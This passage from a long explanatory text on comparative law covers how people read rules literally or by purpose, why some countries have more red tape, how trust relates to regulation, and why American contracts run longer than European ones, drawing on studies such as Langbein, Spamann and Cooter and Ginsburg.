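If people in one country expect 60 per cent of others to obey and people in another expect 20 per cent, this line predicts that 51 per cent will obey in the first and 39 per cent in the second. If people then revise their expectations to match what they have seen, the figures become 48 and 45 per cent, and both soon settle at about 47. The calculation is rough and comes from a laboratory task, and people can rarely see how many others pay their taxes. Still, it suggests that a lasting national difference in obedience needs something else to sustain it, such as a difference in enforcement.

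Weber and colleagues analysed the answers of 360 students, drawn from one university or college in each country. The 80 Moroccans all attended an agricultural college in Meknès, and 89 per cent came from families with at least average incomes, compared with 42 per cent of the Turkish students. The researchers had chosen Morocco and Turkey for their similarity, so a gap this large shows how unrepresentative of a country the students at one college can be.

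### The letter and the spirit of a rule

A person can be willing to obey a rule and still have to decide what it covers. Suppose a woman who is tired of cleaning her carpets bans shoes in her house. One visitor puts on brand-new shoes in her hall and walks in, which breaks the rule as worded but does no harm. Another walks in barefoot with muddy feet, which obeys the wording but dirties the carpet. Psychologists use cases like these to test whether people go by the letter of a rule or its spirit.

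*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) compared how literally people in 15 countries read rules. Participants relied mostly on the letter of the rule, but how strongly they did so varied markedly between countries. The variation came from how far people let their moral opinion of an act affect their verdict on whether it broke the rule. Where people kept the two judgments separate, they read rules more literally. People in a more literal country may simply treat a verdict of "rule broken" as a statement of fact and not as blame, and do not necessarily admire written law.

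Legal experts were more literal than laypeople because they were more inclined to ignore their moral opinions of the act. Law schools may train people to do this, or people who already think this way may be more likely to study law. In related experiments, people who had time to reflect gave more weight to a rule's text, and less to its purpose, than people who had to answer quickly.

Hannikainen also tested why literal reading might arise at all, using a game in which two players earn money if they give the same verdict without talking to each other. The players kept more closely to the literal meaning when agreement paid. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. Suppose 60 per cent of people think that clean new shoes in the hall are fine, and 40 per cent think they are not. Two strangers who each follow their own opinion will agree with probability

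$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52,$$

or about half the time. If both go by the wording, they will always agree, because both can see that shoes are shoes. The wording may give a silly answer, but it's the answer a stranger can predict.

This is a good argument for literal reading where people disagree about morality, since judges, officials and citizens need to guess how others will read the law. It implies that countries with deeper moral disagreements should read their laws more literally. But the game involved pairs of people, so it cannot test a prediction about countries.

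Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) reports an online survey experiment that recruited more than 5,000 people. These volunteers judged short, invented cases with nothing at stake. Officials may read the same rule more literally if they have to defend their decision to a superior, and less literally if they have to face the person affected.

### Polish and Brazilian legal professionals

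Comparing Poland and Brazil is useful for testing whether a country's legal culture changes how people read a rule. Both have civil-law systems, but legal scholars describe their judges as near-opposites.

Polish judges normally start with the wording of a statute and turn to its purpose only if the wording is ambiguous or absurd. In a sample of Polish administrative rulings from 1999 to 2004, more than 81 per cent of the judges' arguments rested on sources within the law, such as the text of the statute and earlier decisions, and only 7 per cent on constitutional principles. Scholars trace this habit to the communist period, when literal reading suited the official theory of law but also let judges keep the party's ideology out of their rulings.

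Brazilian judges, by contrast, often appeal openly to justice. In a national survey, 58 per cent of lower-court judges rejected the idea that a judge should put the text of statutes above constitutional principles. Luiz Fux, who later joined the country's Supreme Federal Court, wrote in a ruling about a patient with a rare disease that if torn between the law and justice, he would choose what he thought was more just.

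Researchers first checked whether lawyers in Brazil and Poland shared this view of their judges. They asked 133 law graduates, mostly academics, to rate their own judges against foreign ones on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant about the same. For formalism, Brazilians gave their judges 3.00 and Poles gave theirs 4.67.

The researchers then gave Polish judges, law students and laypeople four cases that an earlier team had used in Brazil. In one, a woman needs an expensive drug that is not on the list the state pays for, and the health minister has refused to make an exception. Participants had to say whether a court should overturn the refusal. Some read only a general question about such situations, some read about a particular woman, and some also learned her name, age and home town. Across the four cases, 36 per cent favoured court intervention when they read the general version, 44 per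 cent when they read about a particular person, and 48 per cent when they also had the personal details.

The Brazilians had reacted in the same way, and the researchers found no sign that either country was more willing to intervene or more easily swayed by detail. Among legal professionals, 47 per cent of Poles and 40 per cent of Brazilians chose the less literal outcome. This is the opposite of what the two countries' reputations suggest, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Law students were the most literal group in the Polish sample, with 39 per cent choosing the less literal outcome, compared with 48 per cent of judges. This may be because students still remember their lessons on interpretation, while judges have learned how much discretion they have.

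Several things could explain why Polish judges' reputation for literalism, so strong in the legal literature, did not show up in the experiment. Law professors were comparing their own judges with foreign ones, whom they probably know less well. The Polish sample had about 70 judges, most of whom worked outside administrative law, the subject of all four cases. Most importantly, judges answering a questionnaire face neither appeals nor a backlog. In court, Polish judges have reason to fear that a higher court will overturn a ruling that strays from the text, and when they have too many cases, they can save time by dismissing some on procedural grounds. If that is why their rulings look so literal, the cause is how courts work rather than how Poles read, and a Polish judge who moved to a Brazilian court might soon write rulings like those of Brazilian judges.

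### What people think law has to be

People may also differ in what they think a law is. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that commands count as law only if they meet eight conditions. They must be public and understandable, for example, and must not punish people for acts that were legal at the time. He illustrated this with the story of a king called Rex, who tried to rule by laws he kept secret.

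In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues put these conditions to 3,054 people in 11 countries, in nine languages. Half judged whether any laws break the conditions, and half judged whether any could. People upheld the conditions 54 per cent of the time when asked about actual laws and 81 per cent of the time when asked what was possible. Many people therefore contradict themselves, thinking that secret or retroactive laws exist and also that they could not exist. This is partly because many took "could" to mean something closer to "should".

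The pattern held in all 11 countries, whether their courts were strong or weak. One of the eight conditions is that officials enforce the law as announced, so the ideal of keeping to the published text seems to be widely shared, even among people who know that officials often fall short of it. The contradiction was small in India and Britain but large in Brazil and Poland, which again had similar results even though their judges have opposite reputations.

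Nationality may not be the reason for that variation, though, because the samples also differed in other ways. The Indian and British participants came from online panels, whose members take surveys regularly, while the researchers found the Brazilians and Poles by word of mouth. The Colombians were students who took part for extra credit and were 22 on average, whereas the Dutch participants averaged 46. Samples like these also miss most people who are poor, elderly or rarely online, who make up a much larger share of the population in India or Cambodia than in the Netherlands. Educated people who answer questionnaires are probably more alike across countries than whole populations are, in which case such experiments understate how much nations differ.

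## Why do some countries have more red tape than others?

Researchers have mostly tried to explain red tape by a country's inherited legal tradition, its people's distrust of one another, or the way its institutions enforce rules. The case for legal tradition has weakened. Economists reported in 2003 that civil-law courts were more formal than common-law courts and that formal courts were slower, but the gap between the two traditions largely disappeared once the World Bank corrected its data. Distrust is a better predictor of how many steps a new business must complete, although not among poor countries. Heavy regulation may also make people less trusting. Neither legal tradition nor distrust explains the United States, where opening a business is easy but regulators are unusually legalistic.

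### Opening a business

In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues counted the official steps required to open a small firm in 85 countries in 1999. They used the same imaginary firm for every country, one that was domestically owned, based in the largest city, had 5 to 50 employees and needed no special permits. They also assumed that officials worked efficiently and took no bribes, so their figures probably understate what most founders went through.

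| Country | Official steps | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| New Zealand | 3 | 3 |
| France | 15 | 53 |
| Italy | 16 | 62 |
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 |
| Dominican Republic | 21 | 80 |
| Average of 85 countries | 10.5 | 47 |

A founder in New Zealand went online to get a company name approved, then to register with the companies registrar and the tax office. A French founder needed the mayor's permission to use a home as an office, proof of a clean criminal record and a certificate of marital status. The French founder also had to publish a notice in an approved journal and deposit the firm's capital, which the bank froze until it saw proof of registration.

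A long list of steps for starting a firm is red tape only if the steps fail to do their job. Djankov and colleagues found that countries with more steps did not have better products, cleaner water or fewer accidental poisonings, as they should if the steps kept out firms that would cheat customers or pollute rivers. These countries did have more corruption and larger unofficial economies. This fits the tollbooth theory, in which officials create steps so that they can charge people for getting through them. Only about half a step in the average country concerned health, safety or the environment, partly because the imaginary firm was in a business with no special environmental rules.

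Corrupt countries may also have more dishonest firms to screen out, so the correlation between corruption and red tape does not show whether the steps protect the public. Governments with stronger limits on their power required fewer steps, even compared with governments of equally rich countries. This is better evidence, because if the steps protected the public, the governments most answerable to the public should have required more of them. But democracies also tend to have better courts and a freer press, so they may have less need to screen firms in advance.

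Official counts can also misrepresent what people do. In Georgia, a founder faced 13 steps, 69 business days and $375 in fees, but for $610, or $235 more, a legal advisory firm would complete the process in three days.

French-law countries tended to require more steps than common-law countries. La Porta and colleagues count this as evidence for legal origins theory, their view that civil law favours state control.

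### Formal procedure in court

Djankov and colleagues then applied the same approach to courts. Their formalism index adds seven scores, each between zero and one. These cover the need for professional judges and lawyers, the use of writing, the duty to cite the law, restrictions on evidence, the powers of higher courts, the formalities for notifying the defendant, and the number of steps. A score of zero represents a dispute settled by a sensible neighbour, which would take three steps. Evicting a tenant or collecting on a bounced cheque took 8 or 9 steps in some countries and 40 to 45 in others.

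The researchers included the cheque case partly because eviction rules might simply reflect a country's sympathy for tenants, but the two cases gave similar results. Legal origin alone explained about 40 per cent of the variation in formalism between countries. Cases took longer in more formal courts, and business people rated those courts less honest, less consistent and less fair. The researchers found no sign that formality secured justice, at least in simple disputes like these.

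They also argued that formality was a cause of bad courts rather than a response to them, because colonisers had imposed it on many countries. Balas, La Porta and colleagues later calculated the index for 40 countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that the gap between the traditions had not narrowed. That would be surprising if the differences were only a colonial leftover that each country was gradually correcting.

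### Spamann's corrected figures

All of this depends on the index being accurate. The World Bank used a similar survey of lawyers for its *Doing Business* reports, which compared business regulation around the world, and corrected the figures over the following years. Some of the early ones were plainly wrong. The first report gave the time from a creditor filing a lawsuit to enforcing the judgment in Tunisia as seven days, which the Bank later changed to 565.

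Spamann (2010), in *Legal Origins, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, repeated the comparison with the corrected data, which covered up to 181 countries between 2003 and 2008. The case was now a seller suing a buyer who refuses to pay for goods. The original and corrected counts of steps for 2003 had a correlation of only 0.33, so the first ranking of countries was a poor guide to the second. Converting Spamann's regression results back into ordinary units gives these typical values:

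| Legal family | Steps | Days | Cost (% of the sum claimed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | 38 | 560 | 29 |
| French civil law | 39 | 590 | 31 |
| German civil law | 33 | 450 | 19 |
| Scandinavian civil law | 31 | 360 | 14 |

The differences between common-law and French-law courts are small enough to be due to chance. German and Scandinavian courts look better than both, but those countries are also richer on average, and most of their advantage becomes statistically insignificant after adjusting for income.

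The Bank had stopped publishing the formalism index, so Spamann and an English barrister recoded eviction cases for four countries and documented the law behind each score. The scores below leave out the number of steps, so the scale runs from zero to six.

| Country | Original score | Spamann: what the law requires | Spamann: what courts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.54 | 2.76 | 2.96 |
| Germany | 3.38 | 1.83 | 2.37 |
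| United States | 2.75 | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| England | 2.08 | 2.33 | 2.53 |

France is still the most formal, but Germany goes from second place to last, and England is no longer an outlier. The contrast between Britain's long statutes and its informal courts is therefore weaker than the original index suggested. Even the remaining differences come from how the index weights its parts. With equal weights, the four countries' courts are almost indistinguishable in practice.

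Spamann adds that common-law procedure was notoriously cumbersome when the British Empire was growing, which counts against the idea that English law spread informal justice around the world. Common-law countries began to create small-claims courts only in the 1970s, whereas France had used informal local justices for small disputes since its Revolution.

Spamann's reply has limits. He recoded only four countries and did not test the figures on opening a business, and the World Bank's data leave out appeals, which lawyers believe are more common in civil-law countries. In a commercial rating of how reliably people honour contracts, French-law countries still did worse than common-law countries of similar income. Greater corruption seemed to account for about half of the gap between common-law and civil-law countries as a whole. German and Scandinavian countries did at least as well as common-law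 ones, so civil law as such is probably not the problem in French-law countries.

Court cases seem to take longer in countries that require more steps, whatever their legal tradition. In Spamann's data, 10 per cent more steps went with roughly 9 per cent more days in court.

### The end of *Doing Business*

In September 2021 the World Bank (2021) stopped publishing *Doing Business* because of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), Bank insiders, under pressure from national governments, had pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so. The affected data included figures for China, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan (The Kathmandu Post, *World Bank Group suspends Doing Business report*, 2021).

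The studies of legal origin used data from before those editions, so the manipulation does not undermine them. Their problems come from honest coding errors. But the affair is a reason to be careful with later data. Governments cared about their published ranking and could improve it by simplifying procedures for the imaginary firm without helping real firms in other cities or industries.

The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, began in 2024 with 50 economies. It gives no overall ranking, and it combines expert opinions with surveys of firms about their experiences. It also scores the quality of rules and public services, so a country no longer does well just by having few rules. This makes it a better test of whether rules are red tape. However, the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so researchers cannot use them to follow a country's reforms from the 2000s to the present.

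### Why distrustful citizens vote for regulation

Legal origins theory traces differences in regulation to the legal systems that colonisers left behind, while *Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, links them to how much people trust one another. The paper measures generalised trust as the share of survey respondents who say that most people can be trusted. Across 57 countries, those with less trust required more steps to open a business, and trust alone accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The relationship held after allowing for income, education and population.

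The economists' 2010 model shows how it could be reasonable for people in countries with little trust to want officials to have more power, even though those officials tend to be corrupt.

In the model, people first become civic or uncivic, depending on how their families raise them, and $\alpha$ is the share who are civic. Each person can then open a business and earn an amount equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, or not open one and earn nothing. Civic owners harm nobody, but an uncivic owner pollutes or cheats, doing harm worth $e$ to everyone else. This harm is assumed to be greater than 1, so it always exceeds what the owner earns.

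People then vote on whether a new business should need a permit. If it does not, everybody opens one and earns a half on average, so the total benefit to society is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} - (1-\alpha)\,e.$$

If it does, officials decide who gets a permit, and these officials are as likely to be uncivic as anyone else. A civic official can't tell good applicants from bad ones and refuses them all. An uncivic official sells permits. A bribe of $b$ is worth paying only for people who would earn more than $b$, who make up a share $1-b$ of applicants, so the official's income is proportional to $b(1-b)$ and is highest when the bribe is a half. Civic applicants refuse to pay. The only people who open a business are therefore uncivic applicants who meet an uncivic official and would earn more than a half. They make up $(1-\alpha)^2/2$ of the population and earn three-quarters on average, so society's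 total is

$$R = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} - e\right).$$

Suppose that $e$ is 1.5 and only 20 per cent of people are civic. Without permits, 80 per cent of the population run harmful businesses, and the total is −0.70. With permits, 32 per cent do, and the total is −0.24. Most of the officials are corrupt, but the bribes they demand still keep out many people who would do more harm. Voters who know this can still choose permits. They would prefer to ban private business altogether, which would bring the total up to zero. If 90 per cent of people were civic, the total would be 0.35 without permits and slightly below zero with them, so the same voters would choose no permits. With these numbers, the vote changes when about 63 per cent of people are civic.

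The vote then affects how families raise their children. Where nobody needs a permit, uncivic people have no advantage, and civic people get a very small bonus in the model for being easier to work with, so families raise civic children. Where permits are compulsory, civic people never get to open a business. Uncivic people can expect to earn $\tfrac{3}{8}(1-\alpha)$ more, a third of it from their own businesses and the rest from taking bribes as officials. In the society where 20 per cent of people are civic, the difference is 0.30, so families raise uncivic children and distrust grows.

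Because each situation reproduces itself, the model has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody is civic and there are no permits, and another in which nobody is civic and everybody wants permits. Two countries with identical laws and incomes could end up with opposite outcomes because their people began with different expectations of one another.

The economists admit that their assumptions are extremely strong. In the model, honest officials simply refuse everyone, and the good outcome depends on a tiny bonus that serves only to break ties. The model also has no courts to punish polluters afterwards, which is one way that countries with few permits deal with harmful firms. The assumption that officials are about as honest as their fellow citizens has better support, since diplomats from more corrupt countries left more parking tickets unpaid in New York.

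### Testing the model

If the model is right, distrustful people should want more government control. In surveys from the 1990s, 92 per cent of Russians, 78 per cent of Spaniards and 60 per cent of the French thought the government should control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in Nordic and English-speaking countries. The pattern also appears among people in the same country. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted others were four percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, twice the effect of being unemployed. But distrust predicts differences between countries much better than it predicts any one person's opinions. In a worldwide survey of more than 70,000 people, distrustful people scored only 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale of how much responsibility the government should have.

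The claim that regulation affects trust is harder to test. Aghion and colleagues used the fall of communism, when governments in societies with little trust suddenly allowed private business after banning most of it. Their model predicts that such a change lowers output and trust, increases corruption and creates demand for the return of state control. Output did fall, and 81 per cent of people in these countries said that corruption had grown since 1989. The share who thought that taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more than in rich democracies, and distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points more. Distrust of other people, the model's main concern, rose by only 2.5 points more, which could be due to chance. The collapse of an entire economic system could also have made people more cynical even if deregulation had no effect.

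The link between distrust and regulation does not hold among poor countries. Some exceptions are former communist countries with little trust and few rules, which the economists regard as still in transition. Finland, Norway and Sweden are also exceptions, with very trusting people but rigid employment laws. Strong trade unions may produce detailed rules for reasons unrelated to distrust.

Economists want to find something that affects regulation but doesn't directly affect trust, so that they can tell which causes the other. Aghion and colleagues reject legal origin for this purpose because colonisers probably brought their attitudes with their laws.

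### Culture or procedure?

In a 2014 conference paper, *Culture and the Cost of Contract Enforcement*, the economist Claudia Williamson compared the two explanations. She combined the steps, days and money it takes to enforce a contract into one index from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Court formalism alone explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in the index or any of its parts. A measure of culture that combines trust, respect for others, a sense of control over one's life and a low regard for obedience explained 21 per cent of the index's variation. When the analysis included both, culture still mattered and formalism usually did not. A country with 20 percentage points more trust scored about 0.10 higher on the index.

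Cline and Williamson (2020), in *Trust, regulation, and contracting institutions*, extended this to as many as 86 countries between 2000 and 2015. Countries with more trust regulated their courts less and had smaller unofficial economies, better auditing and more research spending. Heavy court regulation seemed to go with worse results on these measures, but the apparent harm shrank once Cline and Williamson took trust into account, so distrust probably explains some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to procedure.

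These results favour culture, but less strongly than they seem to. The 2014 paper treats the number of steps and days as a result of culture and formal law, whereas the 2020 paper treats the same World Bank figures as the regulation that produces results. The figures cannot be purely a cause or purely a result. The formalism scores also come from the original data that Spamann found unreliable, and random errors in a measure make its effect look smaller than it is, so trust may have appeared to matter more partly because formalism was badly measured. Trust was also no longer statistically significant in the 2014 paper when Williamson allowed for education, which tends to be higher in trusting countries.

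### Adversarial legalism

Under either theory, the United States should have little red tape, because it is a common-law country with fairly high trust. In 1999 the official cost of opening a business there was less than half a per cent of average annual income, yet American companies complain a lot about regulation.

The political scientist Robert Kagan attributes this to adversarial legalism, a style of government in which people make policy, enforce it and settle disputes largely through lawyers and lawsuits. He contrasts it with bureaucratic legalism, in which officials apply uniform rules from above and outsiders have less influence. The French founder collecting certificates was dealing with bureaucratic legalism. An American founder faces fewer demands at the start, but may later face a regulator who insists on the letter of the rules, a private lawsuit over the same matter, and a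 judge who can overturn whatever the regulator agreed to. An index of the steps required before opening a business doesn't measure these later burdens.

Kagan's explanation also involves distrust, in this case of government. Since the 1960s Americans have asked their government for much more protection against pollution, discrimination and injury, while keeping a constitution designed to stop anyone in government from becoming too powerful. Congress could not simply trust a strong civil service to provide the protection, so it wrote detailed statutes and let citizens enforce them in court. Cooter and Ginsburg's explanation of long statutes is similar. In Aghion's model, by contrast, people distrust business more than they distrust officials.

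*Regulatory Encounters* (2000), edited by Kagan and Lee Axelrad, uses ten case studies to examine whether the American style makes a practical difference. Each case follows a multinational company that did similar business in the United States and in at least one other rich democracy, such as Japan, Canada, Britain, Germany or the Netherlands. Comparing the same company's operations in different countries removes many of the differences that complicate studies of whole countries, such as those in industry, technology and management.

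American rules were generally more detailed, and American officials were quicker to use formal penalties. Officials in Europe and Japan relied more on discussion and persuasion. In the United States, the companies spent more on lawyers and paperwork and found it harder to predict what the law would require.

The results differed much less than the procedures. In most cases the other countries' standards were about as strict, and the American approach did not protect the public noticeably better. One manufacturer's American plants were no cleaner than its comparable plants in Japan, although American regulators treated it far more legalistically. In a study of dismissals in the United States and Canada, more money went to dismissed workers in Canada, where the law entitled them to notice or pay, while in the United States the company spent more on lawyers and on avoiding lawsuits. Both countries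 share the common-law tradition, so legal origin cannot be the reason for this difference.

Ten cases cannot establish how regulation works in general, and much of the evidence came from company managers, who have reasons to complain about regulators. The companies were also large and cared about their reputations, so they might have behaved well under any system. Lawsuits and heavy penalties may do more to restrain firms that would otherwise cheat. Kagan also credits adversarial legalism with giving ordinary people ways to challenge powerful institutions that a system run by officials would not. A comparison of compliance costs leaves out that benefit.

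## Why are contracts longer in some countries than in others?

American business contracts are usually much longer than European ones for similar deals. The best explanation is probably that American lawyers write more to keep their clients out of slow, expensive and unpredictable courts, much as Congress writes detailed statutes because it distrusts whoever will apply them. But lawyers also copy old clauses out of habit, and some of the extra text gives no one any protection. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers' experience. The best-known word counts cover only European countries. Among these, countries with longer statutes also tended to have longer private agreements.

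### Van Hecke's share exchange

A 1962 article by the Belgian legal writer Georges van Hecke describes a share exchange in which a 1,400-word contract replaced about 10,000 words of American drafts. The European businessman had never dealt with American lawyers, and their two drafts shocked him so much that he nearly gave up the deal. Van Hecke blamed the length alone, though some people take a long contract as a sign of distrust. The two sides started again from a draft by the European's own lawyer. The Americans agreed that it covered everything they really needed, and both companies signed it and kept to it.

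The other 8,600 words may still have been useful, since most of a contract matters only if something goes wrong, and in this example nothing did. But the American lawyers could evidently do without those words when they had to, so why did they write them in the first place?

Van Hecke suggested three reasons, and Langbein (1987), in *Comparative Civil Procedure and the Style of Complex Contracts*, tested each of them.

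### Perfectionism, federalism and case law

Van Hecke's first reason was that American businessmen will pay high fees for a "perfectly watertight" contract, while Europeans doubt that such a thing exists. Langbein objects that this restates the puzzle without explaining why Americans want watertight contracts.

Explanations from national culture have the same weakness. As Cooter and Ginsburg point out, Hofstede thought that countries uncomfortable with uncertainty write more precise laws, but he used American individualism to explain why American contracts are longer than Japanese ones. Uncertainty avoidance could hardly explain both, because Japan scores much higher on it than the United States. A theory that needs a different trait for each kind of document is very hard to test.

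Drafting styles also change within a country. Prussia's civil code of 1794 had 19,000 sections, while the German civil code that replaced it about a century later is known for its brevity. Langbein adds that the main American antitrust statutes are short and the federal pension law is very long, although the same legislature passed them all.

Van Hecke's second reason was federalism. An American lawyer does not know which state's courts will hear a dispute, so the contract has to work in all of them. Langbein thinks this is overstated, because the states' contract laws differ less than those of European countries. All the states except Louisiana build on English common law and had adopted the whole of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings.

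Langbein concedes that American courts had become less predictable about which state's law they would apply, but this does not explain why American contracts are long. Americans also write long documents where the problem hardly arises, as in sales of land or family trusts. Langbein, a trust lawyer, describes enormous, detailed documents as normal in routine trust work.

The third reason was that European private law is codified and American private law mostly is not. A European lawyer can write "force majeure", meaning an event beyond the parties' control, and rely on the code and its commentators for the details, while an American, on this view, has to list the fires, floods and strikes. Langbein finds the example odd, since the common law has similar concepts, and looks instead at what American clauses do. The one clause van Hecke quoted provides that singular words include the plural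 and neuter words include the masculine and feminine. No American state requires such a clause and no European code contains such a rule, so the clause cannot be making up for the lack of a code.

Langbein sees some merit in the third reason. American law students learn from decided cases, which may make them more alert to unusual facts than students who learn general principles. Some clauses exist because a drafter wanted to avoid the result of a particular case. But European courts produce plenty of case law too, so he doubts that this contrast explains such a large difference.

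### Drafting to avoid the courts

Langbein finds that most of the length comes from clauses meant to cover what might go wrong in the particular deal and clauses that repeat default rules. The second kind is more puzzling, because default rules would apply anyway.

He argues that American contracts are longer because lawyers do not trust the courts to find and apply the right rule. State judges vary widely in quality, and many owe their jobs to politics or elections. A jury of randomly chosen people may have to decide a dispute about finance or engineering, and it need not give reasons. Before the trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses with little supervision from the judge. Each side usually pays its own lawyers whatever the outcome, so a company with a hopeless case can still use a lawsuit to inflict costs on the other side. In Germany, a career judge directs the inquiry,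 appoints neutral experts and writes a reasoned judgment, and the loser pays the winner's costs.

Few contracts end in court, but a careful lawyer plans for a bad outcome. Suppose that a clause costs $c$ to write, that there is a probability $p$ that the point will matter, and that leaving it out would then cost the client $L$. Writing the clause is worthwhile if

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose a lawyer needs $2,000 worth of time to write a clause about a problem with a 1 in 100 chance of arising (all figures here are invented). If a lawsuit over the gap would cost $500,000 in the United States, the expected loss without the clause is $5,000, so the clause is worth writing. If the same dispute would cost $60,000 in Germany, the expected loss is $600, so it is not. Standard clauses are much cheaper because law firms copy them from one deal to the next. If copying one costs $20 and the chance of needing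 it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss without it is $50 for the American firm and $6 for the German firm, so the clause is still worth including only for the American firm.

The same reasoning explains why Americans and Europeans both use fairly simple letters for small deals. It isn't worth paying a lawyer $20,000 to draft a $10,000 contract.

England shares the common law and the adversarial trial with the United States, so if either made contracts long, English contracts would be long too. Van Hecke had heard from a lawyer that the English resisted American drafts about as strongly as other Europeans did, and Langbein had heard similar reports. English contracts were generally longer than those on the Continent but far shorter than American ones. England lacks the features of American courts that Langbein thinks lawyers fear most. Its commercial cases have no juries, its judges are appointed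 on merit, the parties have less power to demand evidence, and the loser pays the winner's legal costs.

Wills also support his argument. An American lawyer who left standard provisions out of a will, such as those limiting a court's supervision of the accounts, could be liable for malpractice, while a German lawyer may confidently recommend a will of a few sentences. Nobody negotiates a will with an opponent, so hard bargaining cannot explain the length of American wills.

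Langbein's case has gaps, however. He relies on what lawyers told him and did not measure contract length himself. Most of his evidence about European courts comes from Germany, which may make other Continental courts look better than they are. In Cooter and Ginsburg's samples of ten civil judgments per country, German judgments averaged 2,737 words and French ones 548, so the losing party in France may learn much less about why it lost. In the corrected World Bank figures, German-law courts were faster than common-law courts, but French-law courts were not. If slow courts alone produced long contracts, French-law countries should have long contracts too.

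Arbitration, in which the parties appoint a private judge, is also a problem for Langbein's theory. A company that avoids the ordinary courts should need less protection from them, but American lawyers keep the long clauses anyway. Langbein suggests they fear a court will interfere with the arbitrator's decision. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to refute.

Merger agreements between American public companies offer a stricter test of whether lawyers write longer contracts when they trust judges less, because some are under the law of Delaware, whose judges have a reputation for expertise in company law. The Delaware agreements were generally longer than those under other states' law, even after researchers allowed for the size and complexity of the deal and the quality of the law firms. The researchers concluded that the older contract a lawyer happened to start from probably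 mattered far more than the state's law.

Langbein accepted that habit and drafters' incentives also play a part. Managers at large corporations like to show their superiors that they thought of everything. In a big law firm, many people work on a draft, and each wants to leave a mark on it. Longer contracts also contain more places for clauses to conflict, which can cause the litigation the contract was meant to prevent. Lawyers then tend to respond by adding another clause to the next contract.

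### When the standard terms are good enough

Claire Hill and Christopher King argue in their 2004 article *How Do German Contracts Do As Much with Fewer Words?* that German parties stop drafting sooner because the law, trade associations' standard forms and shared business norms already supply acceptable terms. In the formula above, $L$ is small because both sides can accept the term that fills the gap, whereas in Langbein's explanation it is small in Germany mainly because a dispute about the gap would be cheap and its outcome predictable.

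Two invented clauses about the sale of machinery show how this works. The American clause is a long paragraph in which the seller promises that the machines will match their specification for 12 months, and the buyer must report defects in writing within 30 days. The seller then chooses whether to repair the machine, replace it or refund the price. The buyer has no other remedy and cannot claim lost profits. A sentence in capital letters excludes every other warranty, including the warranty of fitness for ordinary use that American law would otherwise imply.

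The German contract says that the buyer has the statutory rights for defects, and that these expire after 12 months. The German Civil Code defines those rights. The buyer can first demand repair or replacement, and if that fails, can reduce the price or withdraw from the contract. The buyer can also claim damages if the seller was at fault. The Commercial Code requires a business buyer to inspect the goods promptly and report any defects.

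The German clause is short only because the seller accepts the rules in the codes as good enough. The codes leave the seller liable for lost profits in some cases, and a seller who wants to avoid that has to negotiate an exclusion and write it into the contract. American law also has default rules about defective goods, so an American seller could write a short clause too, but the one in this example prefers to change those rules.

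If Hill and King are right, German contracts should be longer in new kinds of business, where neither the codes nor the trade associations have developed suitable terms yet. If Langbein is right, American contracts should be shorter when the parties can count on a good court. The Delaware agreements count against Langbein's prediction, and nobody seems to have tested Hill and King's with word counts. Both explanations could easily hold at once, since good default rules are of little use if courts apply them badly.

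Langbein mentions another reason why Germans may write shorter contracts. German courts hold every contract to a broad duty of good faith, so the parties cannot prevent judges from intervening by writing more terms. Very detailed terms may even look like an attempt to take advantage of the other side.

### Word counts from thirteen countries

Cooter and Ginsburg provide some of the few figures on this question, because they counted the words in private agreements on works councils as well as in the laws.

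Cooter and Ginsburg used English versions of the laws where they could. For the others, they adjusted for each language's wordiness by comparing the length of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in different languages. It has 1,741 words in English, 1,272 in Finnish and 1,955 in Dutch, so they multiplied the length of a Finnish law by 1,741/1,272, or 1.37, and that of a Dutch law by 0.89. They also tried other texts, including the Book of Genesis, and found roughly the same ranking of languages.

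These corrections are tiny compared with the differences between the laws. The laws on liability for defective products ranged from 509 words in Austria to 2,699 in Britain, and those on online commerce from 1,669 in Sweden to 17,735 in the Netherlands. The Dutch law on works councils, however, was shorter than most, at 4,620 words, so a legislature's wordiness can vary by subject.

The private agreements came from an exception in the works-council directive, which let multinationals avoid its requirements by reaching their own agreement with their workers before the national laws took effect. About 450 did so, and each agreement named the country whose law would apply to it. Cooter and Ginsburg collected roughly half of the agreements and calculated the average length for each country, using a random sample of ten for countries with more than ten.

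| Country | Words in works-council law | Agreements counted | Average words per agreement | Lawyers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5,546 | 4 | 1,908 | 7.69 |
| Belgium | 7,600 | 10 | 2,812 | 10 |
| Denmark | 3,015 | 3 | 2,287 | 6.99 |
| Finland | 1,204 | 6 | 1,469 | 2 |
| France | 4,562 | 10 | 1,994 | 5.49 |
| Germany | 6,133 | 10 | 1,824 | 7.69 |
| Ireland | 8,260 | 8 | 2,134 | 15.38 |
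| Italy | 4,810 | 4 | 1,195 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 11,916 | 2 | 3,187 | 16.67 |
| Netherlands | 4,620 | 10 | 2,537 | 4.34 |
| Norway | 509 | 5 | 1,600 | 4 |
| Sweden | 4,668 | 10 | 1,641 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 20,676 | 10 | 2,384 | 15.38 |

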